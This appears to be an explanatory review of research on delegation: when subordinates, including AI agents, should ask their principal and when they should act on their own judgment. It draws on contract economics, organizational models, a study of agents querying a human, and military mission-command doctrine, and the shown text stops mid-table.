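# What research on delegation says about when subordinates should ask and when they should use judgment

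## Delegation and the choice between asking and acting

In delegation, one person or body, the delegate, does work on behalf of another, the principal. Managers act for shareholders, soldiers for a commander, junior doctors for the senior doctor in charge, and human or AI assistants for the person who gives them tasks. A delegate inside a hierarchy is a subordinate. Every delegate has some discretion, meaning choices they may make without approval, and sooner or later meets something the instructions do not settle. They can then ask the principal, look for the answer elsewhere, or decide alone.

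A manager might tell an assistant to book a two-day meeting in May for about 20 people and name a budget, but not mention the dates, how good the venue should be, or what cancellation terms are acceptable. The assistant could send back three questions within a minute, or book a hotel that afternoon and forward the confirmation. Either could be good or bad work, depending on what the assistant can find out without asking and how hard the booking is to undo.

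### Why instructions run out

A more careful manager would have written a longer brief, but it would still have left gaps. Economists have studied this problem through contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance that could arise, and real contracts fall well short of that. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) described actual contracts as badly worded, ambiguous and missing important things. Tirole (1999) thought almost every economist would agree that contracts are incomplete, although the profession had not settled on how to model this.

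*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects reasons from economics and law why contracts leave gaps, and these apply equally to a two-line email. People fail to imagine some circumstances and decide that others aren't worth the effort of thinking through and writing down. Some requirements are hard to describe. In Hart's example, a power plant needs "pure" coal, but nobody can list in advance every impurity that might matter, and ten years later ash turns out to be the problem. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and prefer to decide then, so the manager who writes "about 20 people" may be waiting for replies.

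Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that, for much the same reasons, designers cannot fully specify what they want from an AI system. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

For Hart, the important question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves out. Between a manager and an assistant, that is usually the manager, but the manager is not there when the hotel rings back. Herbert Simon, who helped found the study of decisions in organizations, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that superiors affect the work only so far as they influence the decisions of the people who carry it out. For example, a major can choose a machine gunner's position and objective, but the gunner fires the gun.

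So the person with the right to decide is often not the person who faces the decision, and some economic theory overlooks this difficulty. *Authority inside the firm* (Baudry and Tinel, 2004), a review of the economics of authority, quotes a 1990 model by Hart and John Moore in which the employer never has to give an order, because the employee figures out what the employer wants and does it. Baudry and Tinel object that this doesn't explain how authority actually works. It also doesn't help the assistant if nothing in their experience of the manager shows whether the manager would prefer a cheap hotel or a quiet one.

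### Two ways to get it wrong

A subordinate under-asks by acting alone when the principal would have wanted a say, and over-asks by consulting the principal when the answer was not worth the interruption. Asking takes the principal's time, delays the work, and can cause other losses, such as a room that another customer takes in the meantime. Formal models balance the two errors by comparing the value of an answer with the time, delay, and other losses involved in getting it.

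Both definitions depend on what the principal would have wanted, regardless of the outcome. An assistant who pays a large non-refundable deposit without asking has under-asked even if the meeting goes well. Under-asking is therefore hard to count, because a researcher who looks only at results will miss the cases that turned out well. Over-asking is even harder to see because it takes up the manager's time without causing an obvious loss like a forfeited deposit.

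*Who's Got the Monkey?* (Oncken and Wass, 1974), a *Harvard Business Review* article, gives the best-known description of a manager who takes on subordinates' problems. A subordinate meets the manager in the corridor and says "we've got a problem". The manager knows enough to get involved but too little to decide on the spot, so promises to think about it. The manager now has the next move (the "monkey" of the title), and the subordinate waits, occasionally asking about progress. With four subordinates who each hand over three such problems a day, the manager has 60 by Friday. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, and it changes how one should estimate the time a question takes. Reading the question may take ten seconds, but learning enough to answer it can take an hour, and the subordinate has often done that learning already. "What should we do about the venue?" takes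 the manager far longer to answer than a choice between two named hotels with their prices.

### Four kinds of gap

Simon divided the elements of any decision into facts and values. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) explains that nobody can answer "what should we do?" without both. A delegate can lack either one. Even with both, they can lack the authority to act or have an order that no longer makes sense. These four problems need different responses.

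To choose dates for the booking, the assistant mostly needs missing facts. Checking twenty calendars and a few hotels' availability will narrow May to two or three possible pairs of days, and the manager probably knows less about either than the assistant could learn in an hour, so the assistant should investigate first. If that fails, the assistant can send a request for information, a question that seeks a missing fact or preference, to whoever has the fact, who is often not the principal.

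The manager's preferred standard of venue is unstated, and a delegate might discover it by researching the manager but not by researching hotels. Last year's venue and the size of the budget are both evidence. General norms also help, often so well that nobody notices a gap in the instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid by the box to carry boxes across a room and finds a vase in the way. The agreement does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it because any competent member of the community knows that breaking it would be wrong. They then consider two variations. In one, the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and nobody cares about vases. In the other, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will hurt their chances. Applying the norms now requires local knowledge, and a delegate who lacks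 it should ask if there is time.

Cancellation terms are partly a matter of preference, but they can also raise a question of authority. Suppose a hotel offers a lower rate for a non-refundable deposit. The assistant knows the price, the dates, and that the manager likes to save money, but may not have permission to put the money at risk. A budget limits how much they may spend, but it is less clear whether it also covers how much they may lose if the meeting falls through. Comparing more hotels would not give them that authority. The assistant needs to make a request for permission, a question that seeks approval for an action the delegate already understands. A sensible assistant might also ask for a general rule, such as a sum below which they may accept such terms without asking, so that one interruption gives them more discretion for every later booking.

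Requiring subordinates to seek permission can discourage them from coming up with ideas. Hart imagines a power plant that buys the coal mine next door and employs the former owner as its manager. She has an idea for running the mine better. As owner she could have carried it out, but as an employee she needs permission, and the new owner can use the veto to keep some of the gains. Knowing this, she has less reason to come up with ideas. The argument depends on a conflict of interest, meaning that the delegate and the principal would choose differently even with the same knowledge. It would apply much less to an assistant who has no stake in which hotel is booked.

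Events have not overtaken any order in the original brief, but they could at any time. If in April the company sent eight of the 20 people abroad for all of May, the order would still be clear and the budget still available, but following the order would mean holding the meeting without those eight people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a commercial example in which a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, and then a hurricane destroys the crop. Read literally, the promise still stands, though neither party meant it to cover that situation. In such cases the delegate has to go back to the intent, meaning the purpose and end state behind the steps ordered, and promptly tell the principal what has changed, preferably with a proposal. If the manager is on a flight and free cancellation ends at midnight, the assistant may have to act on the purpose alone. Armed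 forces that practise mission command, in which commanders state the intent and leave the method to subordinates, prepare people for that situation.

A subordinate who mistakes one kind of gap for another asks the wrong question or doesn't ask at all. An assistant who treats the deposit as a missing fact compiles a fourth comparison table while the discounted rate expires. An assistant who treats the venue standard as a matter of permission asks "May I book the Grand?" and gets a yes from a manager who would have preferred somewhere plainer but never learned it was available.

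### Between silence and a question

Subordinates also have options besides asking and acting. Oncken and Wass describe five degrees of initiative that a manager can show towards a boss or the wider organization, and the scale fits any delegate. They ranked the degrees by how much control each leaves the delegate over the timing and content of the work.

| Degree of initiative | Control it leaves | In the meeting booking |
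|---|---|---|
| 1. Wait for an instruction | None | Do nothing until the manager names dates |
| 2. Ask what to do | Timing only | "Where should I book?" |
| 3. Recommend, then act on the answer | Timing and content | Send two priced hotels, say which is better and why, and book after the reply |
| 4. Act, and tell the boss at once | Timing and content | Place a free hold on rooms and send a note straight away |
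| 5. Act, and report in the routine way | Timing and content, to the greatest extent | Check 20 calendars and mention the result in the weekly update |

Oncken and Wass told managers to bar subordinates from using the first two degrees, and to agree on a degree for each problem before the subordinate leaves the room. The second piece of advice is more useful because it allows different degrees for different parts of one task. The assistant can settle the dates at degree 5 and still bring the deposit to the manager at degree 3.

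The ban on asking what to do is less harsh than it sounds. A subordinate at degree 3 has to think the problem through first but still consults the manager, so a decision that depends on the manager's unstated preferences can still reach the manager. The ban can work badly when the subordinate lacks information. If only the manager knows that a client may join on the second day, a recommendation made without that fact wastes an hour that a one-line question would have saved. Oncken and Wass wrote from the overloaded manager's perspective and offered no data, so their article is useful for identifying the options but is weak evidence for how often to use each.

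How much degrees 3 and 4 differ depends on whether the principal can still reverse the action. If a subordinate places a free hold on rooms and promptly tells the manager, the manager has nearly as much control as if the subordinate had asked first, and the subordinate doesn't have to wait for an answer. An equally prompt note about a non-refundable deposit reaches the manager too late to get the money back. When an action can't be undone, degree 4 protects the principal little more than degree 5 does.

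### The zone of acceptance

Delegates also judge the orders they receive. Chester Barnard, a telephone company president, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person receiving it accepts it. That person must understand the order, believe it is consistent with the organization's purpose and compatible with their own interests, and be able to comply. Most everyday orders fall within what Barnard called a zone of indifference, where people accept them without consciously questioning them. The zone widens as the rewards of belonging to the organization increasingly exceed the burdens, so it is narrow for people who are barely persuaded to stay.

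Simon adopted the idea as a zone of acceptance and built a model on it. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares two ways of buying work. Under a sales contract, the parties fix a particular task and its price in advance. Under an employment contract, the worker takes a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, from a set the worker is willing to accept. The model shows when it is rational to prefer employment and what limits the parties would put on the employer's authority. Employment addresses the problem of incomplete instructions by letting the employer see how circumstances develop before deciding what the worker should do. Baudry and Tinel find a similar view in the work of the economist Oliver Williamson, in which employees obey willingly within the zone as long as they expect fair pay and an employer who respects its limits.

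The zone of acceptance, meaning the orders a delegate will follow without argument, is different from discretion, which covers the choices a delegate can make without asking the principal first. The assistant would be equally willing to book a conference centre or a country hotel, so both orders lie inside the zone, but the manager may still want to be asked before the assistant chooses between them. An order to put the deposit on the assistant's own credit card may well fall outside the zone. If the assistant responds by asking "did you mean my card?", the question is probably an objection, and a manager who treats it as a request for information will have misunderstood it.

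A wide zone of indifference speeds compliance, but it can also lead subordinates to carry out bad orders. People who do not care which order they receive have little reason to notice when one has stopped making sense. An obliging assistant might book 20 rooms for a group that has shrunk to 12. According to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to believe, nearly two decades after his book, that moral responsibility might guide people in organizations better than executive authority. The article suggests replacing indifference with ethical acceptance, in which members follow an order because they find it right. Such members would presumably question more orders, including some sound ones.

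### Why the evidence may disagree

Researchers have studied the choice between asking and acting in very different ways. A formal model yields an exact rule, but the rule depends on assumptions about what each party knows and how burdensome it is to ask. Military doctrine and agency law set out what subordinates ought to do, which is weak evidence of what they do. In a laboratory or a simulation, the experimenter can fix the right answer and count both needless questions and failures to ask, but the stakes are usually small. Hospital studies have real stakes, but a study that starts from patients who came to harm will find cases where someone should have called and miss the needless calls. Surveys record how much freedom people believe they have, and observers of skilled assistants notice the questions they ask more easily than the ones they resolve alone. If people seem to ask too little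 in one body of work and too much in another, the settings may differ, or each method may have been able to detect only one kind of error.

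## What formal models say about when to ask

Under the simplest formal rule, a delegate should ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm the error would cause, is greater than the burden of asking.

Suppose the assistant in the meeting example has found a hotel and is 80% confident that the manager would approve of it. Asking would cost $100 in the manager's time and delay. If the booking is non-refundable and a wrong choice would waste $3,000, acting alone has an expected loss of 0.2 × $3,000 = $600, so the assistant should ask. If the hotel charges $50 for cancelling, the expected loss is 0.2 × $50 = $10, so the assistant should book and report. The assistant is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule based only on confidence, such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure", gets one of the two bookings wrong.

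Let c be the delegate's confidence, L the loss from an error and Q the cost of a question. Asking and acting have the same expected cost when (1 − c) × L = Q, or c = 1 − Q/L. If a question costs 100 and an error would cost 3,000, the assistant should ask unless at least 96.7% sure. If an error would cost 500, the threshold falls to 80%. With a 50 cancellation fee, the question costs more than the mistake, so the threshold is negative and the assistant should not ask however unsure it is.

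This version assumes that the reply will be right. If a distracted manager would still get it wrong one time in ten, asking cuts the chance of error from 20% to 10%, and the question about the 3,000 payment is worth 300 instead of 600. A reply that could not change what the assistant does is worth nothing. But one reply can cover many decisions. An assistant who is 80% sure about a 300 deposit has an expected loss of 60 and shouldn't spend 100 to ask about it, but if ten such deposits are coming up, a question that settles all of them prevents an expected loss of 600.

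Economists and computer scientists have long used this reasoning. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe its use in team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s to study people who share a goal but see different information. Under what managers call management by exception, workers act independently in normal conditions and call an emergency meeting when one of them sees something abnormal. Given a fixed cost for the meeting, Marschak and Radner could work out which signals were abnormal enough to justify it. These signals serve as escalation triggers, which are events listed in advance that oblige the delegate to contact the principal. In computing, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, cite Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh expected costs and benefits when deciding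 whether to act or to consult its user.

The rule works only if delegates know their own chance of error, and estimating that is harder than doing the arithmetic. An assistant who feels 98% sure, but is right only 80% of the time in such cases, will make the non-refundable payment without asking and lose 600 on average to save 100. An assistant who feels 80% sure but is right 99% of the time will spend 100 on asking to avoid an expected loss of 30. Worse, a newcomer who has never heard of cancellation terms will not notice the gap in their knowledge and will put the chance of error near zero. The most direct evidence on how well people judge their own chance of error comes from hospital studies of junior doctors.

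### Common problems and rare ones

The expected-cost rule takes the delegate's knowledge as fixed, but an organization can also choose what its delegates learn. Luis Garicano modelled that choice in 2000, in what Garicano and Prat call a knowledge hierarchy. Workers in the model face both common and rare problems. Learning to solve a type of problem is costly, and passing a problem on takes up the recipient's time whether or not they know the answer. In the efficient arrangement, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up to specialists, who pass the rarest further up. Each layer is smaller than the one below because fewer problems reach it.

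In a simplified version, suppose it costs an assistant 200 a year to learn and keep up with any one type of problem, and each question still costs 100. Non-refundable deposits come up twelve times a year. Asking every time would cost 1,200, so the assistant should learn the company's deposit policy. A speaker's visa trouble comes up once a year, so the assistant should ask about it for 100 instead of learning visa rules for 200.

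Now suppose a messaging system cuts the cost of a question to 10. Twelve questions about deposits then cost only 120 a year, so the assistant should ask each time rather than learn the policy. If instead a searchable handbook cuts the cost of learning to 50, while questions still cost 100, even the yearly visa problem is worth learning. Lower communication costs therefore move decisions up the hierarchy, while lower learning costs move them down. In Garicano's model, messaging systems and handbooks have opposite effects on how much workers decide for themselves, although both are usually grouped together as information technology. Later researchers tested this prediction with data from firms.

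Garicano's results depend largely on two assumptions. The first is that everyone wants the same thing, so nobody hides or exaggerates problems. The second is that workers recognise the problems they cannot solve, so they never confidently give a wrong answer. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to train people in than for predicting whether a half-trained person will call for help.

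### When the delegate wants something different

When the delegate and the principal want different things, the principal cannot take what the delegate says at face value. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared letting a better-informed delegate make the decision with having the delegate report to the principal, who then decides. Dessein found that the principal does better by handing over the decision unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

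To see why, let the right standard of hotel be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the assistant knows this number. The manager's loss is the square of the distance between the hotel booked and the right standard, so large misses are much worse than small ones. The assistant likes comfort and always wants a hotel 0.1 above the right standard. With full discretion, the assistant books 0.1 too high every time, and the manager's loss is 0.1² = 0.010.

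If the manager decides instead, the assistant has a reason to exaggerate. If the manager believed exact reports, an assistant who knew the right standard was 0.42 would report 0.52, so exact reports are not credible. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that only vague messages can be credible in this situation. With a conflict of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages. The assistant reports "modest" if the right standard is below 0.3 and "good" if it is above. The manager then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right standard is exactly 0.3, the assistant would like 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the assistant gains nothing by switching messages.

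Guessing the middle of a range of width r gives an average squared error of r²/12. The manager's expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031, which is three times the loss from letting the assistant decide. The same calculation gives these results for other sizes of conflict.

| Conflict of interest | Loss if the delegate decides | Distinct messages in the best report | Loss if the principal decides after the report |
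|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

In this example, the principal should take the decision back only when the conflict passes about 0.29. Reports carry no information from 0.25 onwards, so the principal would then be deciding without any information from the delegate. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain Dessein's result by noting that a small bias shifts the delegate's own decisions slightly but damages communication far more. The example assumes equal chances and squared losses for convenience. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) uses the same assumptions to study investors and their advisers because they allow explicit solutions.

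A requirement to get approval works like a veto, and Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the principal's and delegate's interests conflict to an extreme degree. A delegate who expects to be overruled shapes the proposal to get it through, so the principal loses some of the information that made delegation attractive. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) showed that this result fails in another model of the veto, which Marino considered reasonable. The case against requiring permission therefore depends on how one models the approval procedure.

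For yes-or-no decisions, asking and delegating may lead to the same outcome. *Accept or Reject* analyses a principal who must approve or refuse a project and has no information of their own. When the subordinate's report is informative, the outcome is the same as under delegation. If asking takes any time, the manager who knows nothing about hotels and approves every recommendation would do better to stop requiring them.

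Principals can also give partial discretion. In a model that Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof built for an experiment, a worker knows which of three projects suits the circumstances. The worker and manager usually agree, but in one situation the worker prefers the project that is worst for the manager. With the payoffs they chose, the manager should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, rule out the most dangerous one if it is between about 52% and 70%, and leave the worker no choice below that. Similarly, a spending limit on the hotel booking rules out the Grand but lets the assistant choose among the rest.

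Dessein's main result depends on conditions that often fail in ordinary work. The principal must know which way the delegate leans and by how much. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that when the delegate's bias is uncertain, the principal may prefer communication to delegation. The delegate must also already have the information. If the delegate first chooses what to learn, delegation leads them to learn what is best for themselves. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* identifies situations in which communication beats delegation because the need to persuade the principal makes the delegate gather information equally useful to both.

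The remaining condition in Dessein's model, that the principal has no relevant private information, matters most for everyday questions. The manager in the meeting example does have such information, because they know how much comfort is appropriate but haven't written it down. Nothing in Dessein's comparison counts against an assistant asking for that information. His result is relevant to requests for permission and to managers who want a report before every decision.

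### Initiative and interference

Dessein assumed that delegates already have the information they need. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, studied what motivates them to acquire it. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority but little information will approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

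In the model, the boss and the subordinate each choose how hard to investigate. If the boss keeps formal authority and is informed, the boss chooses their own favourite option and the subordinate's research is wasted. Subordinates who expect this do less research. Hart described the same problem with the mine manager who needs permission for her ideas, but here the boss interferes through knowledge as well as through a veto.

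In a numerical example of the trade-off, the manager's favourite hotel is worth 1 to the manager, and the assistant's favourite is worth 0.9. The assistant gets 0.8 from the assistant's own favourite and 0.4 from the manager's. Finding out about the hotels with probability e takes effort that lowers the assistant's payoff by e²/2. The manager's own effort is fixed and gives the manager a 50% chance of knowing the options. The assistant chooses e = 0.4 if the manager can overrule and e = 0.6 if not. The manager does better without the right to overrule, with an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.68 with it.

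If the manager has a 90% chance of knowing the options, the comparison narrowly reverses, to about 0.91 with the right to overrule and 0.90 without it. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep decisions they know well from experience. They expect principals to hand over decisions that matter little to them but a lot to the subordinate, as well as decisions on which they can trust the subordinate.

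In their model, urgency leads the boss to investigate briefly and approve. The boss can also let the subordinate start without approval and keep the power to stop the work later. Because stopping the work involves a loss, the boss uses this power only when a lot is at stake, so the subordinate keeps some initiative and the boss keeps some control. This arrangement is close to the fourth degree of initiative on Oncken and Wass's scale, in which the subordinate acts and tells the boss at once.

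Oncken and Wass blame a manager's overload on taking on subordinates' problems. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, a firm does best when the boss is somewhat overloaded, because subordinates then know the boss won't have time to second-guess them. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss could instead promise to spend the time on something else, such as golf, but nobody would believe the promise.

In their model, subordinates who fully understand the situation may also ask too little. Telling the boss something useful makes it easier for the boss to investigate, and so more likely that the boss decides. A subordinate gains from this only if the boss's choice would probably suit them better than what they could get by investigating alone. When interests differ enough, the subordinate keeps quiet. The argument assumes that the subordinate has a private stake and that research takes them effort,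 so it doesn't apply to an assistant who has no preference among hotels and would lose nothing by being overruled.

### Decisions that have to fit together

People often justify central control by the need to coordinate. If two departments each send ten people to the May meeting, somebody has to make sure they arrive on the same days. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models an organization with two divisions whose decisions must suit local conditions and also match each other. Each division's manager knows the local conditions and cares more about their own division. Either headquarters collects reports from the managers and decides for both divisions, or the managers talk to each other and each decides for their own.

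When division managers have a greater need to coordinate, they communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. They want the colleagues they must coordinate with to understand their situation correctly. They exaggerate their local needs to headquarters because they expect it to sacrifice those needs for coordination. As a result, however important coordination is, leaving decisions with the divisions works better than giving them to headquarters if the managers' interests are close enough. A delegate whose decision affects a colleague may therefore do better to consult the colleague than the boss, but only if the colleagues can talk to each other and the boss has no information that they both lack.

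### Several agents and one busy person

When several delegates share a manager, one delegate's question can delay another's. Wang and colleagues studied this problem for one person overseeing several AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Unlike the economists' delegates, these agents have no interests of their own, and a central controller decides what each one does.

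Each agent in the model is missing one requirement, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period it can search existing records or do a unit of work that does not depend on the missing requirement. It can also submit a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. The person it asks is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delay, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties.

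An agent does not know whether the records contain the answer, and each failed search makes that less likely. Let p be the initial chance that they do (recoverability) and d the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there (detection). After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

p × d × (1 − d)^k ÷ [1 − p + p × (1 − d)^k].

With p = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the chance of success falls quickly.

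| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records hold the answer | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.30 ÷ 1.00 = 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.15 ÷ 0.70 = 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.075 ÷ 0.55 = 14% |

A version of the expected-cost rule determines whether another search is worthwhile. Suppose the losses are 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer from the person, and 0.1 for each search. If the person is available half the time, the average wait is two periods, so an agent that has already asked saves 3 if it finds the answer itself. It should keep searching in the periods when the person is unavailable until the chance of success falls below about 3.3%, which happens after five failures. When it should first ask depends on the loss from interrupting the person. It should ask at once if that loss is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three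 if it is 8.

Wang and colleagues proved that an agent can be better off asking sooner when it has other work to do. For example, a requirement might have a 50% chance of being in the records, which one search at a cost of 0.1 would settle. Each period of delay, each interruption and each answer costs 1, and the person who can answer is available half the time. If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first costs 3.1 on average and asking first costs 3.3. With one unit of independent work, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55, because searching takes up time the agent could spend working, while an answer can arrive as it works. Asking first then lowers the total cost even though it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

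The saving in this example is tiny and reverses the decision only when the chance that the records hold the answer is between 42% and 52.5%. The effect on demand for the person's time is more general. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. They conclude that designers should not judge agents only by how rarely the agents ask.

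Wang and colleagues proved that when several agents have questions for one person, no score calculated from each task separately always gives the best order for answering them. In their example, adding a third task reverses the best order for the first two without changing either of them. Task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not there. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If task C is also waiting, and only the person can supply its answer, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records. That search will probably succeed, which leaves the person free for C.

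Finding the best plan exactly takes too much computation when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues solved every pair of tasks exactly, measured how much sharing one person raised each pair's cost, and used those increases to estimate the cost of the whole set. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the resulting policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was on average 18% lower than that of always asking and 29% lower than that of searching once before asking. The cost of always asking was 6% above the lowest possible when the person was always available, and 60% above it when the person was available a quarter of the time.

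The gain from accounting for other agents' questions is smaller. Compared with a policy that planned each task well but ignored the queue, the pairwise method saved about 1% in the small sets. In larger simulations, it saved 2% with four tasks and 12% with 48.

Wang and colleagues also ran purchasing tasks in which a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, did the work and a scripted human answered its questions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11% less on average than the policy that ignored the queue, and led to 3.0 questions per set of four tasks instead of 4.0. The saving varied widely, with only ten sets per condition, but it was close to the 9% the formal model had predicted. When the person was always available and searching was still expensive, the two policies cost the same.

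These agents never act on a guess. They have to get the requirement from the records or from the person, so the model leaves out the option of booking the hotel and reporting it, which the expected-cost rule favours when the cancellation fee is 50. The model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the controller is given the chances of success in advance. Wang and colleagues tested the last assumption by giving the policy wrong estimates. Its average cost rose to at most 0.74% above the best possible, but in the worst single case it was 10% above. They did not test what happens when an agent mistakes an outdated record, such as a superseded specification, for the right one. An agent that made this mistake would see no reason to ask. In the purchasing tasks, gpt-6.1-sol recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that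 lacked the answer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how they designed the documents.

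## What military doctrine and agency law tell subordinates to do

Soldiers and commercial agents often have to act before they can be sure what their principal wants. Armies and courts have written rules for them, mostly after defeats and financial losses. These rules are good evidence of what experienced institutions settled on after long argument, but weaker evidence that following them works, because neither armies nor courts tested them against alternatives first.

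### From Jena to the current manual

In 1806 Napoleon routed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. The usual account is that reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst blamed the defeat on rigid central control, and that mission command grew out of their work and that of Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) follows this account, although it misdates Jena to 1809.

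In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Stahel disputes that mission command descends directly from Scharnhorst. Drawing on the German historians Stephan Leistenschneider and Marco Sigg, Stahel traces it instead to 1858, when Prince William, then regent, ordered Prussian generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. William argued that interference spoiled officers' enjoyment of the service, kept juniors from learning independence, and left seniors stuck in the habits of their previous post.

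Moltke had a more practical reason. He thought no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so the officers on the spot had to make the tactical decisions. He also thought commanders who kept intervening would be too busy with other people's work to do their own. Oncken and Wass made much the same complaint about office managers a century later.

Opponents, known as normal-tacticians, wanted binding procedures and standard formations. They feared that an infantry attack with modern rifles would be too complicated to coordinate if every officer improvised. The army rejected their position in its 1888 field manual, but the argument continued until the drill regulations of 1906.

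In a favourite Prussian story, a senior officer rebukes a major for merely following orders, because the king had promoted him to know when to disobey. In the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025), Samuel White, a former infantry officer, sets the story in the war of 1866. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander, told a version in an essay, but Stahel notes that the circumstances are unclear. The story is better evidence of what Prussian officers admired than of how often they disobeyed.

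Stahel reports Sigg's finding, from a study of three German divisions in the Second World War, that junior commanders rarely acted without consulting a superior. This was partly because radio had improved communications and commanders led from the front, so they could direct their subordinates closely. A German training chief put deviation from orders in 1944 at 5%. The divisions fought mostly defensive battles, so officers on the attack may have had more freedom. The effect of radio fits Garicano's prediction that easier communication moves decisions up the hierarchy. Senior generals, by contrast, used their freedom to go against the intent of their orders, which Sigg attributed partly to ambition and rivalry. Their behaviour is an example of the conflict of interest in Dessein's model.

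American doctrine took up similar ideas early. Under the US Army's 1905 regulations, commanders were to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived. The commander's intent became prominent again in 1982. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026) studied the years 1989 to 1993 in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*. They treated new technologies as both a hindrance and a help to mission command, and interpreted the Army's 1993 revision as a correction in favour of mission command.

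By 2012 the Army was using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems. Stenson and Crisco (2019) report in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the 2019 edition of the Army's mission command manual limited the term to the Army's approach to command and brought back "command and control" for the rest. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, still lists that edition as current. The centre that prepared the manual closed in June 2026 and its work moved to another command (U.S. Army, *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*, 2026).

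### The parts of a mission order

A mission order states the result the commander wants and leaves the method to the subordinate. Suppose A Company receives an order to seize a bridge at night, and the enemy blows up the bridge an hour before the attack. Each part of the order helps the company's captain in a different way.

| Part of the order | In this example | What it tells the captain once the bridge is gone |
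|---|---|---|
| Task | Seize the road bridge by 6 a.m. | Very little |
| Purpose | So that a fuel column can cross the river | Another crossing would do |
| Intent | The northern brigade has fuel by noon and keeps advancing | A crossing the column can't reach until evening would not do |
| Limits | No artillery fire on the village | Some methods are still forbidden |
| Coordination | B Company attacks west of the railway at 5:30 | Whom to warn before going that way |

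The U.S. Army wants commanders to write their intent themselves, in a brief paragraph clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. A separate part of the order, the concept of operations, explains how the units' actions fit together. Commanders should leave out anything that standing procedures already cover.

The rest of an order needs more detail when units must work together closely. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, so the order covers those phases in detail. The plan for what the troops do on the ground can be looser. Subordinates have even more freedom in a pursuit, where the Army warns that too much emphasis on synchronization can waste opportunities.

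In *Initiative and Intent* (1997), Ryan, then a US Army major, distinguished the intent, which is the broad aim of an operation, from the commander's intentions, which are the plan for achieving it. Commanders often confuse the two. If a captain whose plan depends on a bridge loses radio contact, the intentions are enough to continue while the bridge is still standing. Once the bridge is gone, the captain needs to know the intent.

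Ryan also named three conditions for initiative. Subordinates must be willing and able to use it, have the authority to do so, and have information that points them in a useful direction. Officers had argued for years about what an intent statement should contain, but Ryan thought they should start from what a subordinate without orders needs to know.

### What a statement of intent should contain

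The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions under pressure, gave a seven-item list of this kind in *Sources of Power* (1998). The items also apply to the meeting booking.

| Kind of information | In the meeting booking |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | Two departments must agree on next year's plan |
| Picture of the desired result | All 20 people in one room for two days, and an agreed plan at the end |
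| Sequence of steps | Settle the dates, then the venue, then travel |
| Reasons for the plan | Dates come first because the main speaker is free only in the third week |
| Decisions that may come up | If no date suits everyone, choose between losing two people and waiting until June |
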